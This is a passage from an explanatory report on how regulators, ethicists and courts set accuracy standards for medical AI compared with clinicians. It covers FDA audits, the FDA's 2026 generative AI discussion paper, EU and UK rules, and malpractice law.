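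Later audits covered more devices and found similar gaps. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) reviewed 903 devices.

| What the public summary reported | Devices |
|---|---|
| A clinical performance study | 505 (56%) |
| An explicit statement that there was none | 218 (24%) |
| Neither | 180 (20%) |

Of the 505 devices with a study, 41 had a prospective study and 12 had a randomised one. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin et al., 2025) examined 691 devices. Only 183 of their summaries gave a sensitivity, and only three reported patient outcomes.

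*Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) counted 148 of 521 devices as prospectively validated, a far higher share than Windecker and colleagues found. The difference presumably reflects a wider search or a looser definition. Even so, the paper found no published clinical validation for 226 of the devices.

These audits cover only public information. Manufacturers may give the FDA studies that never appear in a summary, so a missing figure is weak evidence that nobody did the test. Some devices, such as software that makes a scan less blurry, also need little clinical evidence. But a hospital has only the public information, and for many devices that is too little to compare the device's error rate with that of the hospital's own clinicians.

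### Software the FDA leaves to clinicians

Some clinical decision support software doesn't have to meet any FDA standard of accuracy, because Congress excluded it from the definition of a medical device in 2016. The exclusion covers software that advises health professionals and lets them review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. It doesn't cover software that analyses medical images or advises patients.

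The FDA revised its guidance on this exclusion in January 2026. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that, under the guidance, the FDA considers whether software supports a professional's judgement or replaces it, and whether the professional can independently review its reasoning. Before the revision, the FDA held that software offering a single recommendation fell outside the exclusion. It now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements for such software if only one recommendation would be clinically appropriate and it meets the other conditions.

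The safety of exempt software therefore depends heavily on clinicians catching its errors, but the exemption doesn't require anyone to measure how many they catch. Physicians in the Pakistani trial often followed wrong advice from an LLM, even though they had 20 hours of training and were free to ignore it. Whether clinicians can review the software's reasoning depends on the software and on what they know, but the number of errors that reach patients also depends on whether they have time to review it.

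Showing doctors the software's reasoning helps them catch some errors more than others. If the software recommends a drug without accounting for an allergy, a doctor who reads the explanation may notice that the allergy isn't mentioned. But if the software leaves out a necessary test, the explanation for everything else may still look sound. An LLM's written explanation may also not reflect how the model produced its answer.

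The exemption still has a reasonable justification. Doctors have always used textbooks and drug references that contain mistakes, and the FDA does not test those either. Requiring a trial for all reference software would keep some useful tools away from doctors. The justification is weaker for an LLM that gives a specific answer about a specific patient, because it replaces much more of the doctor's own reasoning than a textbook does.

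### What the FDA proposed in August 2026

MedTech Dive reports that most of the AI devices the FDA has authorised do not use generative AI, the kind that produces new text, images or sound. One exception is UpDoc's software, which the agency cleared through 510(k) in December 2025. According to Innolitics, the software uses an LLM to converse but follows a fixed protocol internally, under a clinician's supervision.

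A system that can answer any question is harder to test. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on how it might test such systems. According to the agency's page, the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change in policy and does not set out what evidence manufacturers will need. It also leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to adopt the ideas. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and key guidance only years later, so formal rules for generative AI may be a long way off.

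The paper starts from the two scales described earlier, which measure how independently software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Innolitics lists the four levels of independence.

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Gives information without directing anyone | A score for cardiovascular risk |
| Directs someone to act | Telling a patient how to adjust their insulin |
| Acts under a clinician's supervision | Preparing an order that a clinician must approve |
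| Acts autonomously | Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat |

The first, second and fourth examples are the FDA's, and the third is an illustration. Risk depends on the harm an error could cause as well as on the AI's independence. The FDA rates autonomously prescribing for strep throat as less risky than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, because the wrong treatment for a stroke can kill.

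The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make a chatbot's instruction to stop taking a drug less directive. It would also assess whole conversations, because a chatbot that starts with general information may end by telling a patient what to do. Arnold & Porter adds that the agency is considering whether software for generalists carries more risk than the same software for specialists, who may be better able to spot a wrong answer.

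Covington identifies two large gaps. The paper does not specify how much evidence a device would need at each point on the grid, and it does not match the grid to the FDA's three existing risk classes. A company developing a chatbot for chest pain could tell that its product is high-risk but not how accurate it has to be.

### An exam, then a placement

The FDA's approach to testing before sale borrows from the way medicine assesses doctors. DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes the agency's reasoning that it "may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input". Medical schools similarly sample a student's knowledge rather than test it on every possible patient, then supervise the student's work before letting the new doctor practise.

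The exam would consist of benchmarks run on the finished product, with all its instructions and safeguards, instead of on the underlying LLM alone. Innolitics lists ten elements in four groups.

| Group | What the benchmarks would test |
|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies, staying within the device's role, admitting uncertainty |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge, gathering information, calculations such as doses, communication |
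| Generalisability | Consistent answers to reworded questions, performance across groups of patients |
| Agentic competence | Planning and carrying out several steps safely, with human checks before irreversible ones |

Several of these elements address failures that an overall accuracy score can hide. Benchmarks that reword questions would have revealed GPT-4o's drop in accuracy when patients sounded emotional, and benchmarks for separate patient groups might reveal that a system does badly for a minority. A chatbot would also score lower for refusing too many legitimate questions.

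Manufacturers would fix their methods and pass marks in advance, and the graders would have to be independent of both the manufacturer and the LLM's developer. Graders could be LLMs, which would make large exams affordable. But Farrow and colleagues found that LLM graders with ready-made rubrics missed many dangerous doses, which suggests that a high score could be misleading. The FDA also recognises that public benchmarks may have leaked into an LLM's training data.

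The pass marks would set how many errors are acceptable. A pass mark of 90% on recognising emergencies would let a chatbot miss one in ten. To find out whether that is better than current care, somebody would have to give nurses and doctors the same exam.

After the exam comes what the FDA calls clinical confirmation. It describes five methods, which Innolitics lists in order of increasing rigour:

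1. running the device on real patients' past records;
2. running it in shadow mode alongside ordinary care, as Penda did;
3. having it talk to actors playing patients;
4. having clinicians judge its handling of real cases;
5. a prospective study, which might be a randomised trial.

The FDA would not require a prospective study for every device, which seems reasonable for software that advises on poison ivy. For software that directs people with chest pain, the first four methods could show whether the advice was right, but not whether patients followed it or ended up healthier. Success at an early stage does not guarantee benefit at a later one. The Nairobi studies found fewer errors in clinicians' records but no clear improvement in patients' health.

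### A panel or a median clinician

Many questions put to a chatbot have no single correct answer. For these, the FDA suggests comparing the device with either a panel of qualified clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care or "a median clinician in practice". The device might have to match or outperform the chosen reference. This is the closest the agency has come to a general human baseline for medical AI, but using the panel could lead to very different decisions from using the median clinician.

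Suppose nine clinicians each see 100 similar patients and make 4, 6, 8, 9, 10, 12, 15, 20 and 30 errors. The median clinician makes 10, so an AI system that makes 10 errors per 100 patients would just meet the baseline.

| Patients | Errors by their own clinician | Errors if the AI replaced the clinician |
|---|---|---|
| 400 who see the four best clinicians | 27 | 40 |
| 100 who see the median clinician | 10 | 10 |
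| 400 who see the four worst clinicians | 77 | 40 |
| All 900 | 114 | 90 |

Replacing all nine clinicians with the AI would prevent 24 errors, because a few clinicians make far more mistakes than the rest. But patients of the four best clinicians would suffer 13 more errors. A health service could avoid this by replacing only the clinicians who do worse than the median, if it knew who they were.

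A panel would set a stricter baseline. If three clinicians who are each wrong 10% of the time vote on a yes/no question, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. Clinicians tend to be wrong about the same patients, so a real panel's error rate would probably be between 2.8% and 10%. Our hypothetical AI would quite possibly fail against the panel, even though it would pass against the median clinician.

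The FDA asks whether the reference clinician should be a generalist or a specialist. The choice should depend on whom the patient would otherwise see. For a chatbot that handles first enquiries, that is usually a nurse or a generalist, and requiring the chatbot to match a cardiologist could keep it from people who have no access to a cardiologist. For software that advises cardiologists, a generalist baseline would be far too low.

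It also raises the choice between testing the device alone and testing it with a clinician, depending on the intended use. In the earlier worked example, clinicians alone were wrong in 15% of cases, clinicians advised by AI in 10.2% and the AI alone in 8%. The advisory version would look safer on the FDA's grid because a clinician makes the final decision, yet it would lead to more errors than the AI alone. Regulators could still have good reason to prefer it if clinicians caught most of the severe errors, so the comparison needs to include the harm each error does.

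DHInsights notes that it is unclear how a baseline of average performance would satisfy patients who are unsure about AI's safety. The Swedish public, for example, wanted AI to miss no emergencies. A device could meet the FDA's suggested baseline and still fall well short of what many patients say they expect.

### Less proof before sale, more checking afterwards

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that sells regulatory services to device companies, proposed this to the agency in 2024 and calls it the most important idea in the paper. It argues that a premarket study covers one version of the software and one group of patients, whereas monitoring continues as both change. Premarket studies can also bankrupt a small company before it sells anything.

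The argument is right about what premarket studies miss, but monitoring finds a problem only after it has affected patients. The number affected depends on how much checking someone does. Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 conversations a month, and the FDA has accepted severe errors in 0.5% of them, but the actual rate is 1%. The chatbot then makes 500 more severe errors a month than the FDA accepted. Clinicians review a random 500 conversations each month and raise an alarm if they find six or more severe errors.

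At the accepted rate, they would expect to find 2.5 severe errors a month and would raise a false alarm in about 4% of months. At the true rate, they would expect to find five, but would raise the alarm in only 38% of months. They would take about two and a half months on average to notice the problem, and by then the chatbot would have made about 1,300 extra severe errors. If they reviewed 5,000 conversations a month, they could set a limit that detected the problem in the first month 99% of the time, with about the same risk of a false alarm. These figures assume that they would recognise every severe error from the conversation alone, which is optimistic.

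The trade is therefore safer for devices whose errors are minor or quickly noticed. It is also safer if the agency requires a certain amount of review, since a promise to monitor a device could otherwise mean very little.

Besides review by clinicians, the FDA is considering repeating the original exam at intervals and watching for drift, a gradual decline in performance. It also has to allow for changes the manufacturer did not choose, because an update to another company's LLM could suddenly alter the answers of a device that runs on it. Arnold & Porter report that the agency is considering a range of controls, from keeping internal records of a change to seeking FDA permission before making it. Manufacturers can already use a predetermined change control plan to get advance approval for certain updates and for the tests each one must pass.

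The FDA's TEMPO pilot (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes) already lets participating manufacturers offer certain digital health devices to patients before authorisation while they collect data on how the devices perform. Medical Device Network describes this as a new, risk-based approach to enforcement. The agency sought about ten manufacturers, and eligible conditions included heart and metabolic disease. It has selected at least one device that uses generative AI, a therapy system from the company Limbic, according to *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (Giese, 2026).

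The pilot could produce evidence that no premarket test would provide, especially about how patients use such systems at home. Whether it can show benefit will depend on the comparator. Some users' symptoms would have improved without the device, so if a company reports only that its users' symptoms improved, the FDA will also need to know what happened to similar patients who did not use it.

The FDA has not agreed to every request for less premarket review. In April 2026, it rejected a petition from the radiology AI company Harrison.ai that would have made it easier for large developers to bring devices to market (Aguilar, 2026, *FDA rejects proposal to deregulate AI devices*).

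### Comments and legal objections

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026, and the FDA received more than 500 responses, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Commenters disagreed more about who should do the checking than about whether AI should equal a clinician.

Groups representing doctors and hospitals want manufacturers to be responsible for safety and performance. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports their argument that manufacturers are best equipped to evaluate these tools. Manufacturers know more about how their software works, but only the hospital can readily see what happened to the patient, so a manufacturer could not count its device's errors without the hospital's help. The American Medical Association called for oversight based on risk, according to an AMA press release.

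In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales but wants the FDA to refine them. The Chamber, a business federation whose members include device makers and AI developers, warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools. Its warning covers errors "in either direction", so it accepts that rules can also be too weak.

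Many of these positions predate the discussion paper. MedTech Dive reported that when the FDA asked in 2025 how to measure AI devices' performance in use, patients called for stronger reporting after sale, while device companies opposed new requirements for every product. According to Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*, the device makers' lobby group AdvaMed had already argued that the agency's powers were sufficient for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology had argued that the agency's routes to market needed updating. The AHA suggested in its comments that detailed monitoring plans could simplify clearance, which is close to the exchange the FDA later raised.

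The main legal objection concerns the comparison with doctors. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, and expect confusion between regulators. The FDA regulates medical products, while US states license doctors. A state medical board could therefore argue that software that diagnoses patients and prescribes drugs is practising medicine, even if the FDA has authorised it as a device.

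A second difficulty is that the statutory test is whether the software's benefits outweigh its risks, not whether it matches a median clinician. Software that matches the median clinician on average could still make rare errors that the FDA considers unacceptable. Patients who have no clinician could benefit greatly from software that performs below the median. The agency could use the human baseline as evidence about benefit and risk, but it would probably need new legislation to make that baseline the test.

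### Europe and the United Kingdom

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also requires a device's risks to be acceptable when weighed against its benefits to the patient, taking into account "the generally acknowledged state of the art". Manufacturers must also consider the alternatives currently available. Neither requirement means a device must match clinicians, but both make existing care relevant. If radiologists in ordinary practice found 87% of abnormal X-rays, a manufacturer whose system found 70% would have to explain what patients gained in return.

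Government-designated private organisations called notified bodies assess all but the lowest-risk devices. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is usually at least class IIa, the second-lowest of four classes. It moves up a class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm, and to the highest class if that decision could cause death or irreversible harm.

Under this system, the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification in 2022 for ChestLink, which reports some normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. Certification doesn't guarantee published evidence, however. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (van Leeuwen et al., 2021) found no peer-reviewed evidence of efficacy for 64 of 100 AI products certified for sale in Europe. As with the American audits, the assessors may have seen unpublished studies.

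The EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk AI, which includes most medical AI that a notified body has to assess. These systems must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the manufacturer must state. The Act sets no number and does not mention clinicians' error rates. It also requires manufacturers to design systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias. That goes further than the American exemption for decision support, although being aware of a bias does not necessarily prevent it.

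The Act, as passed in 2024, would apply these requirements to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028. A month later it proposed changes to the device rules that would also remove most of the Act's direct requirements for medical devices. The Commission could then add similar requirements through device law if needed.

British device law is based on older EU rules and weighs benefit against risk in much the same way. Great Britain also accepts many devices with European certification. The British device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), has been using a programme called AI Airlock to test ways of assessing AI. In September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules.

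The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), a separate body, advises the National Health Service on which technologies to use and compares them more directly with existing care. In 2023 it recommended that software for finding suspected lung cancer on chest X-rays be used only in research, because there was too little evidence that adding it improved on a clinician's reading. In 2025 it allowed hospitals to use four products that help clinicians find fractures, provided they collect more evidence. In both cases the products could already be on sale, but NICE also asked whether they would improve on clinicians working without them.

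## Ethical and legal arguments about the standard

Regulators weigh a device's benefits against its risks, which leaves open how accurate it ought to be compared with a clinician. Most of the philosophical debate about whether to hold AI and humans to different standards has concerned transparency. Zerilli and colleagues argued for the same standard, and Günther and Kasirzadeh for a higher one for AI. In *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans* (2023), Mainz, Munch and Bjerring extended the debate to accuracy, arguing that it is sometimes acceptable for a hospital to rely on an AI system that is less accurate than the clinicians it replaces.

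### Accepting lower accuracy for speed or savings

Their argument from speed uses the example of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They cite estimates that each hour's delay in treatment raises the risk of death by about 8%, and that a system called Sepsis Watch can predict sepsis a median of five hours before it becomes apparent. The table shows their invented example of 100 patients, which assumes that everyone with undetected sepsis dies.

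| | Clinicians | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 90 | 80 |
| False alarms | 5 | 10 |
| Cases of sepsis missed | 5 | 10 |
| Deaths among missed cases | 5 | 10 |
| Deaths among cases found too late | 10 | 0 |
| All deaths | 15 | 10 |

The AI makes twice as many mistakes, but five fewer people die. Mainz and colleagues say that this reasoning applies only when delay does great harm and unnecessary treatment does little. They consider antibiotics and fluids safe enough for individual patients, though overuse of antibiotics promotes resistance.

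The example also assumes that early treatment saves everyone who gets it. If half the patients had sepsis, the AI would find 40 of them, and its advantage would disappear if five of those 40 died anyway. A bigger problem is that the hospital could use both the AI and clinicians. Clinicians could keep looking for sepsis after the AI has finished, and would probably find some of the ten cases it missed. Speed is therefore a good reason to add a less accurate system, but a much weaker reason to replace clinicians with one.

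One argument for accepting a less accurate system is that, if it is cheaper, it frees money to treat other patients. The loss of accuracy might be small. In a review of bone and joint imaging that Mainz and colleagues cite, AI did worse than clinicians in only 3.8% of studies, by about 5% on average. They also cite an estimate that AI could save Singapore about $15 million a year on diabetic eye screening by 2050. But that estimate assumed no loss of accuracy, so it doesn't show that the savings would justify one.

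The main objection is that the patients who lose may not be the ones who gain. Mainz and colleagues imagine a hospital that uses a cheaper, slightly less accurate system to diagnose stomach cancer and spends the savings on treating broken ankles. A utilitarian would accept this if the total benefit were large enough. Many other philosophers would say that no number of better-healed ankles can justify a missed cancer. Mainz and colleagues reply that their argument still holds when the savings go towards a more serious disease than the one diagnosed less accurately.

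The argument from savings also works only if the savings reach patients. If a private hospital keeps the money as profit, some patients are worse off and none are better off. A national health service can decide where its savings go, but a regulator approving a device usually can't.

### When the alternative is no doctor

The case for a lower standard is strongest for people who would otherwise wait months for care or never get it. The New York Times' *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question* (2026) compares AI-assisted care for acid reflux with an older system in which patients could wait six months for an appointment. Law professor Nicholson Price wants regulators to test AI as an independent tool for places with little medical expertise, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*. He argues that clinicians often lack the time or knowledge to catch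 AI's errors.

Critics worry that using AI without physicians would create second-class medicine. Robert Wachter, who wrote a book on AI in health care, expects physicians aided by AI to provide the best care and care from AI alone to be medicine's "economy class". Emanuel and colleagues (2026) disagree. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, they argue that AI alone is likely to outperform physicians, whether or not they use AI, at cognitive tasks such as diagnosis and prescribing.

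That is mostly a prediction, and some of the people making it could profit from it. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* notes that a venture capitalist and the chief executive of a health technology company helped write the essay. The physician Sumant Ranji objects in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that much of the evidence comes from simulated patients, and that doing better on measured tasks doesn't necessarily mean better care. He cites the Nairobi trial, in which records improved but outcomes did not. In any case, a system that outperforms doctors doesn't need a lower standard.

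A more convincing reply compares these patients' care with what they get now. Suppose 1,000 people have a disease. Doctors see 400 of them and find 85% of those cases, while the other 600 have no doctor. An AI system finds 75% of cases.

| Policy | Found among the 400 | Found among the 600 | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 340 | 0 | 340 |
| AI only for people without a doctor | 340 | 450 | 790 |
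| AI for everyone, with no doctors | 300 | 450 | 750 |

Rejecting the second policy for the sake of equality would leave 450 people undiagnosed. The worry about second-class medicine is more persuasive as a warning that a government with a cheap system may stop paying for doctors, which would turn the second policy into the third. A health service could reduce that risk by approving the system only where no clinician is available.

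### Matching which clinician?

Joshua Liu, a physician who runs a health software company, argues that we should not demand perfection from AI when we already accept human error. He wants AI to be at least as safe and effective as the average clinician before anyone uses it at scale (Liu, 2024). According to the newsletter The Bandwidth, the hospital group Mass General Brigham similarly compares AI with its own current practice.

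The moral case for requiring AI to be as accurate as clinicians, but no more, is that rejecting an equally accurate system prevents no errors overall and gives up its other benefits, such as shorter waits. But if those benefits justify accepting an equally accurate system, they should also count for something when the system is slightly less accurate. A defender of the equal-accuracy standard could reply that a fixed threshold is easier to enforce, and that developers would exaggerate the other benefits if these could make up for lower accuracy. Those are sensible reasons to use equal accuracy as a rule, but they don't show that anything morally important changes at exactly that point.

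A standard of equality also depends on which clinician the AI is compared with. Mainz and colleagues choose the "best, reasonably available human", who will often be the person the AI replaces. Berz points out in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (2026) that an AI that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform the doctor treating a particular patient.

The nine clinicians in the earlier example made between 4 and 30 errors per 100 patients. The median was 10, but the worst clinicians raised the mean to 12.7. An AI system that made 11 errors per 100 patients would fail a test against the median clinician. Yet a patient assigned to one of the nine at random would be safer with the AI, so the mean is the right baseline for that patient. The AI would nearly triple the risk of error for a patient whose own doctor makes only 4 errors per 100.

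Few patients know how often their doctor is wrong, so most are closer to the first position, but a hospital often knows more. If its specialists work during the day and trainees cover the nights, it could use the AI only at night. Replacing both groups because the AI matches their overall average would unnecessarily harm daytime patients.

### Reasons to demand more than equality

One argument for a higher standard is that a faulty AI system can repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it. But a system can meet a high standard for average accuracy and still have such a fault, so staged release and close monitoring address the problem more directly.

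Another argument concerns responsibility. Berz notes that control over an AI system may be spread among its developer, the company that adapts it, the hospital and the clinician. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reports that liability for AI errors remains largely unaddressed. Putting a clinician in charge may only shift the problem to the clinician. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes a specialist who thinks a thyroid nodule is harmless, but an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the flag could lead to needless treatment, while overriding it means extra paperwork and possible blame if the AI was right.

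If patients harmed by AI have nobody to hold responsible, that is a good argument for changing who pays for the harm. Berz suggests that no-fault compensation, which pays injured patients without requiring proof of carelessness, might suit some cases. It is a weaker argument for requiring higher accuracy, because patients harmed by a more accurate system would still have nobody to hold responsible.

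Patients also have little choice about which software a hospital uses. Berz argues that they are entitled to know when AI plays a meaningful part in their care. Doctors may have to tell a patient if they know that a system is less reliable for similar people, but they may not have to say anything if nobody has tested it on such people. This could give hospitals a reason not to test. Telling patients about the AI also helps them little if the hospital offers no alternative. But patients often can't choose their doctor either, so a lack of choice doesn't by itself justify a stricter standard for software.

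One philosophical argument is that imposing a new risk needs more justification than leaving an old one in place. Suppose doctors would miss 15 sick patients and an AI system would miss 12, including 7 of the same patients. The AI would diagnose 8 patients whom the doctors would miss, but it would miss 5 whom they would diagnose. Those 5 might feel that the hospital sacrificed them for the others. Anyone who thinks that causing a new miss is more than 1.6 times (8/5) as bad as failing to prevent one that doctors would have made should reject the system.

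Mainz and colleagues discuss a version of this distinction when they ask whether a less accurate diagnosis harms patients or only withholds a benefit. If a missed diagnosis is a failure to help, then the AI has failed to help 12 people, compared with 15 for the doctors, and has not harmed anyone in the stronger sense. The argument is stronger when AI does something dangerous, such as prescribing a drug that poisons a patient who would otherwise have recovered.

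### The patients harmed by waiting

A higher standard also harms some patients. Suppose a disease has 10,000 cases a year and doctors miss 15% of them. A new AI system would probably miss 12%, but there is a 10% chance that it has a hidden fault and would miss 30%. The table compares three policies over five years, assuming that a one-year trial would always reveal the fault and that the health service would then go back to doctors.

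| Policy | If the system is sound | If it is faulty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use it now, without noticing any fault | 1,500 fewer misses | 7,500 more misses | 600 fewer misses |
| Run a one-year trial before using it | 1,200 fewer misses | No change | 1,080 fewer misses |
| Use it now and find any fault in three months | 1,500 fewer misses | 375 more misses | About 1,310 fewer misses |

If the system is sound, waiting for the trial results in 300 missed diagnoses, but waiting is still better than using the system without monitoring. Starting immediately would be better if the health service could find a fault within three months. The case for delay therefore depends heavily on how well hospitals monitor AI, and few seem to do it well.

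Waiting for a much more accurate system is harder to defend. If a regulator required AI to miss no more than half as many cases as doctors do, and developers needed five years to meet that standard, a reliable system would go unused while doctors missed 1,500 cases that it would have found.

### Judging how errors arise

A doctor can make a wrong decision without being at fault. The bioethicist Melissa McCradden told Fronteras Desk that doctors need good reasons for their decisions. Perhaps people should judge AI similarly, by how its errors arise and whether someone can catch them.

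Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019), in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, observe that engineers can trace every step of a program's calculation but often can't turn it into a simple explanation. Doctors can easily explain their decisions, but nobody can trace what happened in their brains, and the explanation may be wrong. A rule that demanded convincing reasons could therefore favour whoever is more persuasive. Aiersilan (2026), in *Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care*, compares AI hallucinations with human failings such as premature closure (settling on a diagnosis too early). Even if the comparison is right, one kind of error may be much easier to catch.

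Ashley Hopkins and Erik Cornelisse of Flinders University make a more practical proposal in a *Science* commentary, "AI can reason like a physician; what comes next?". Flinders University's *Medical AI moving faster than safety checks* (2026) quotes Cornelisse as saying that AI should be held to standards "comparable" to those for doctors. He is referring to supervision and evaluation, not equal error rates. Hopkins and Cornelisse also warn that a system may go beyond the task researchers tested it on. They give the example of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI did not design to judge how urgently people need care. The Medical Republic's *AI probably not ready for wider deployment in healthcare* reports that it did so anyway and, in one study, underestimated the urgency of more than half the emergencies.

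Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel propose licensing autonomous AI much as doctors are licensed, according to Axios. The American Medical Association's chief executive, John Whyte, insists that physicians stay involved. Taken literally, his position would rule out autonomous AI, however accurate.

An understandable mistake can injure a patient as badly as a strange one, so it is not enough to judge AI only by how its errors arise. Asking whether a doctor acted reasonably is a good way to decide whether to blame them for a particular injury, but a hospital choosing whose judgement to rely on also needs to know how often that judgement is wrong. It makes more sense to add requirements about supervision and scope to an accuracy standard than to replace the standard with them. If a developer says that clinicians will catch the system's errors, someone should test that claim with busy clinicians.

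### How courts judge a doctor's mistake

To prove malpractice in the United States, a patient generally has to show that a doctor provided worse care than a reasonably competent doctor would have, and that this caused an injury. A bad outcome alone is not enough, so a doctor who misses a faint tumour that a careful colleague could also have missed is usually not liable.

English courts apply a similar test. In *Bolam* (1957), a patient was badly injured during electroconvulsive therapy given without a muscle relaxant or restraints. He lost his case because responsible doctors disagreed about whether these precautions were necessary. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords added that the medical opinion supporting a doctor must be logically defensible.

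Legal tests for negligence don't set an acceptable error rate. A doctor who is wrong about 4% of patients can be liable for one careless mistake, while another who is wrong about 15% may have acted reasonably every time.

Courts do consider how much a precaution costs and how much harm it would prevent. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula, in which omitting a precaution is negligent if its cost, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

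*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose an AI second reading costs $5 per patient and prevents one $200,000 injury in every 10,000 patients. It prevents an average of $20 of harm per patient, so its use is justified under the formula. But if it also sends 200 of the 10,000 for unnecessary tests at $1,000 each, the cost rises to $25 per patient and its use is no longer justified. Berz says English courts weigh similar considerations without treating them as a calculation.

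### Could the law require doctors to use AI?

Froomkin and colleagues argue that American malpractice law will eventually require AI diagnosis in specialties where AI is demonstrably better than doctors. They start from the case of the *T.J. Hooper*, a tugboat that sailed in 1928 without a working radio and missed a storm warning. Tugboats did not yet generally carry radios, but Judge Learned Hand ruled that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

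Doctors could once defend themselves more easily in court by pointing to common practice, but this protection has weakened. In 1974, the Supreme Court of Washington found it negligent not to give a patient under 40 a cheap test for glaucoma, although eye doctors did not routinely test people that young. Courts also began to require X-rays for suspected fractures soon after the technology appeared. Froomkin and colleagues expect AI to spread quickly because a clinic can send data to a remote system without buying expensive equipment. Once AI became the standard of care, doctors who used it would be safer from lawsuits than those who relied on their own judgement, unless they followed an obviously absurd AI diagnosis.

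For simplicity, they define a superior system as one that makes significantly fewer errors of one kind and no more of the other. Many systems don't meet this definition because they find more disease but also raise more false alarms. It's much less clear that a court would require doctors to use such a system.

Froomkin and colleagues also worry that if hospitals stopped employing diagnosticians, as they predict, future AI systems would learn mostly from earlier systems' diagnoses, and fewer people would be able to notice mistakes. They call this a "diagnostic monoculture" and want the law to require meaningful participation by physicians. But physicians who overrule correct advice can make care worse, as in the earlier example where AI alone made fewer errors than clinicians using it. Experts could instead audit random samples of the AI's work, as Price proposes, which would preserve some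 independent checking without letting clinicians overrule the AI on every patient.

The law can also adopt a technology too soon. Early studies suggested that electronic monitoring of babies' heartbeats during labour would halve deaths, intellectual disability and cerebral palsy. Later studies undermined this claim, but Froomkin and colleagues report that malpractice verdicts based on it continued. The American Bazaar's *The malpractice question with AI is not what the doctor did* raises a similar concern about the tech investor Reid Hoffman's suggestion that failing to consult AI could one day be malpractice. It argues that people have begun to expect doctors to use AI before there is proof that it improves care.

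### Why better average accuracy may not be enough

Berz, writing mainly about English law, argues that doctors have no general duty to use or follow an AI system just because it is more accurate on average. A court would have to consider the particular patient and doctor, and average accuracy may hide poor results for minorities or people with rare conditions. The analysis covers diagnostic machine learning and excludes generative AI such as chatbots.

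Doctors could have a duty to use an AI system if regulators had approved it, a body such as NICE had endorsed it, and doctors had enough information to understand its limits and interpret its recommendations. A doctor who didn't use it would then need a better explanation than unease about AI, such as that the patient had refused or was unlike the people the developer designed it for.

This seems a better guide to what courts should do now than a rule based on accuracy alone, but parts of it are questionable. NICE's recommendations also rest largely on average results, so a particular patient may still differ from the average even when NICE has endorsed a system. Requiring an interpretable recommendation could also free doctors from any duty to use a very accurate system that nobody can explain, even if patients would do better with it.

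Berz disagrees with Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau less than it appears. They assume that AI has been shown to be better than doctors, while Berz is mostly concerned with what evidence would show that. Berz also accepts that using AI may become part of ordinary competent practice.

Even if a doctor should have used AI, the patient would still have to prove that using it would probably have prevented the injury. That depends on how often the AI is right when doctors are wrong. In the hypothetical hospital audit described earlier, the AI was right in 80 of the 95 cases the clinician got wrong, or 84%. In Zöller and colleagues' comparison, LLMs named the correct diagnosis in only 31% to 51% of the cases that a single physician missed. For most of those models, a patient could not use the average alone to prove that AI would probably have helped. English courts are also reluctant to decide such questions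 from statistics alone.

A doctor who follows wrong advice from an endorsed system has a good but incomplete defence. Berz thinks the doctor could still be negligent for using the system on a type of patient it had not been tested on, or for ignoring symptoms that contradicted its advice. The outcome may depend on records, because a court may draw conclusions in the patient's favour if a hospital fails to keep records that it had a duty to keep. The EU's AI Act would require hospitals to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, but a missed cancer can go undiscovered for two years.

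### When no clinician is involved

Malpractice law fits poorly when software treats patients on its own. Froomkin and colleagues expect claims over such software to move towards product liability, under which a patient can sometimes win by proving that a product was defective, without proving that anyone was careless. But it is unclear whether courts would treat AI as a product or a service. A wrong diagnosis doesn't prove a defect, because even a very good system will sometimes be wrong. To decide whether a system was wrong too often, a court would need an acceptable error rate, and malpractice law has never set one.

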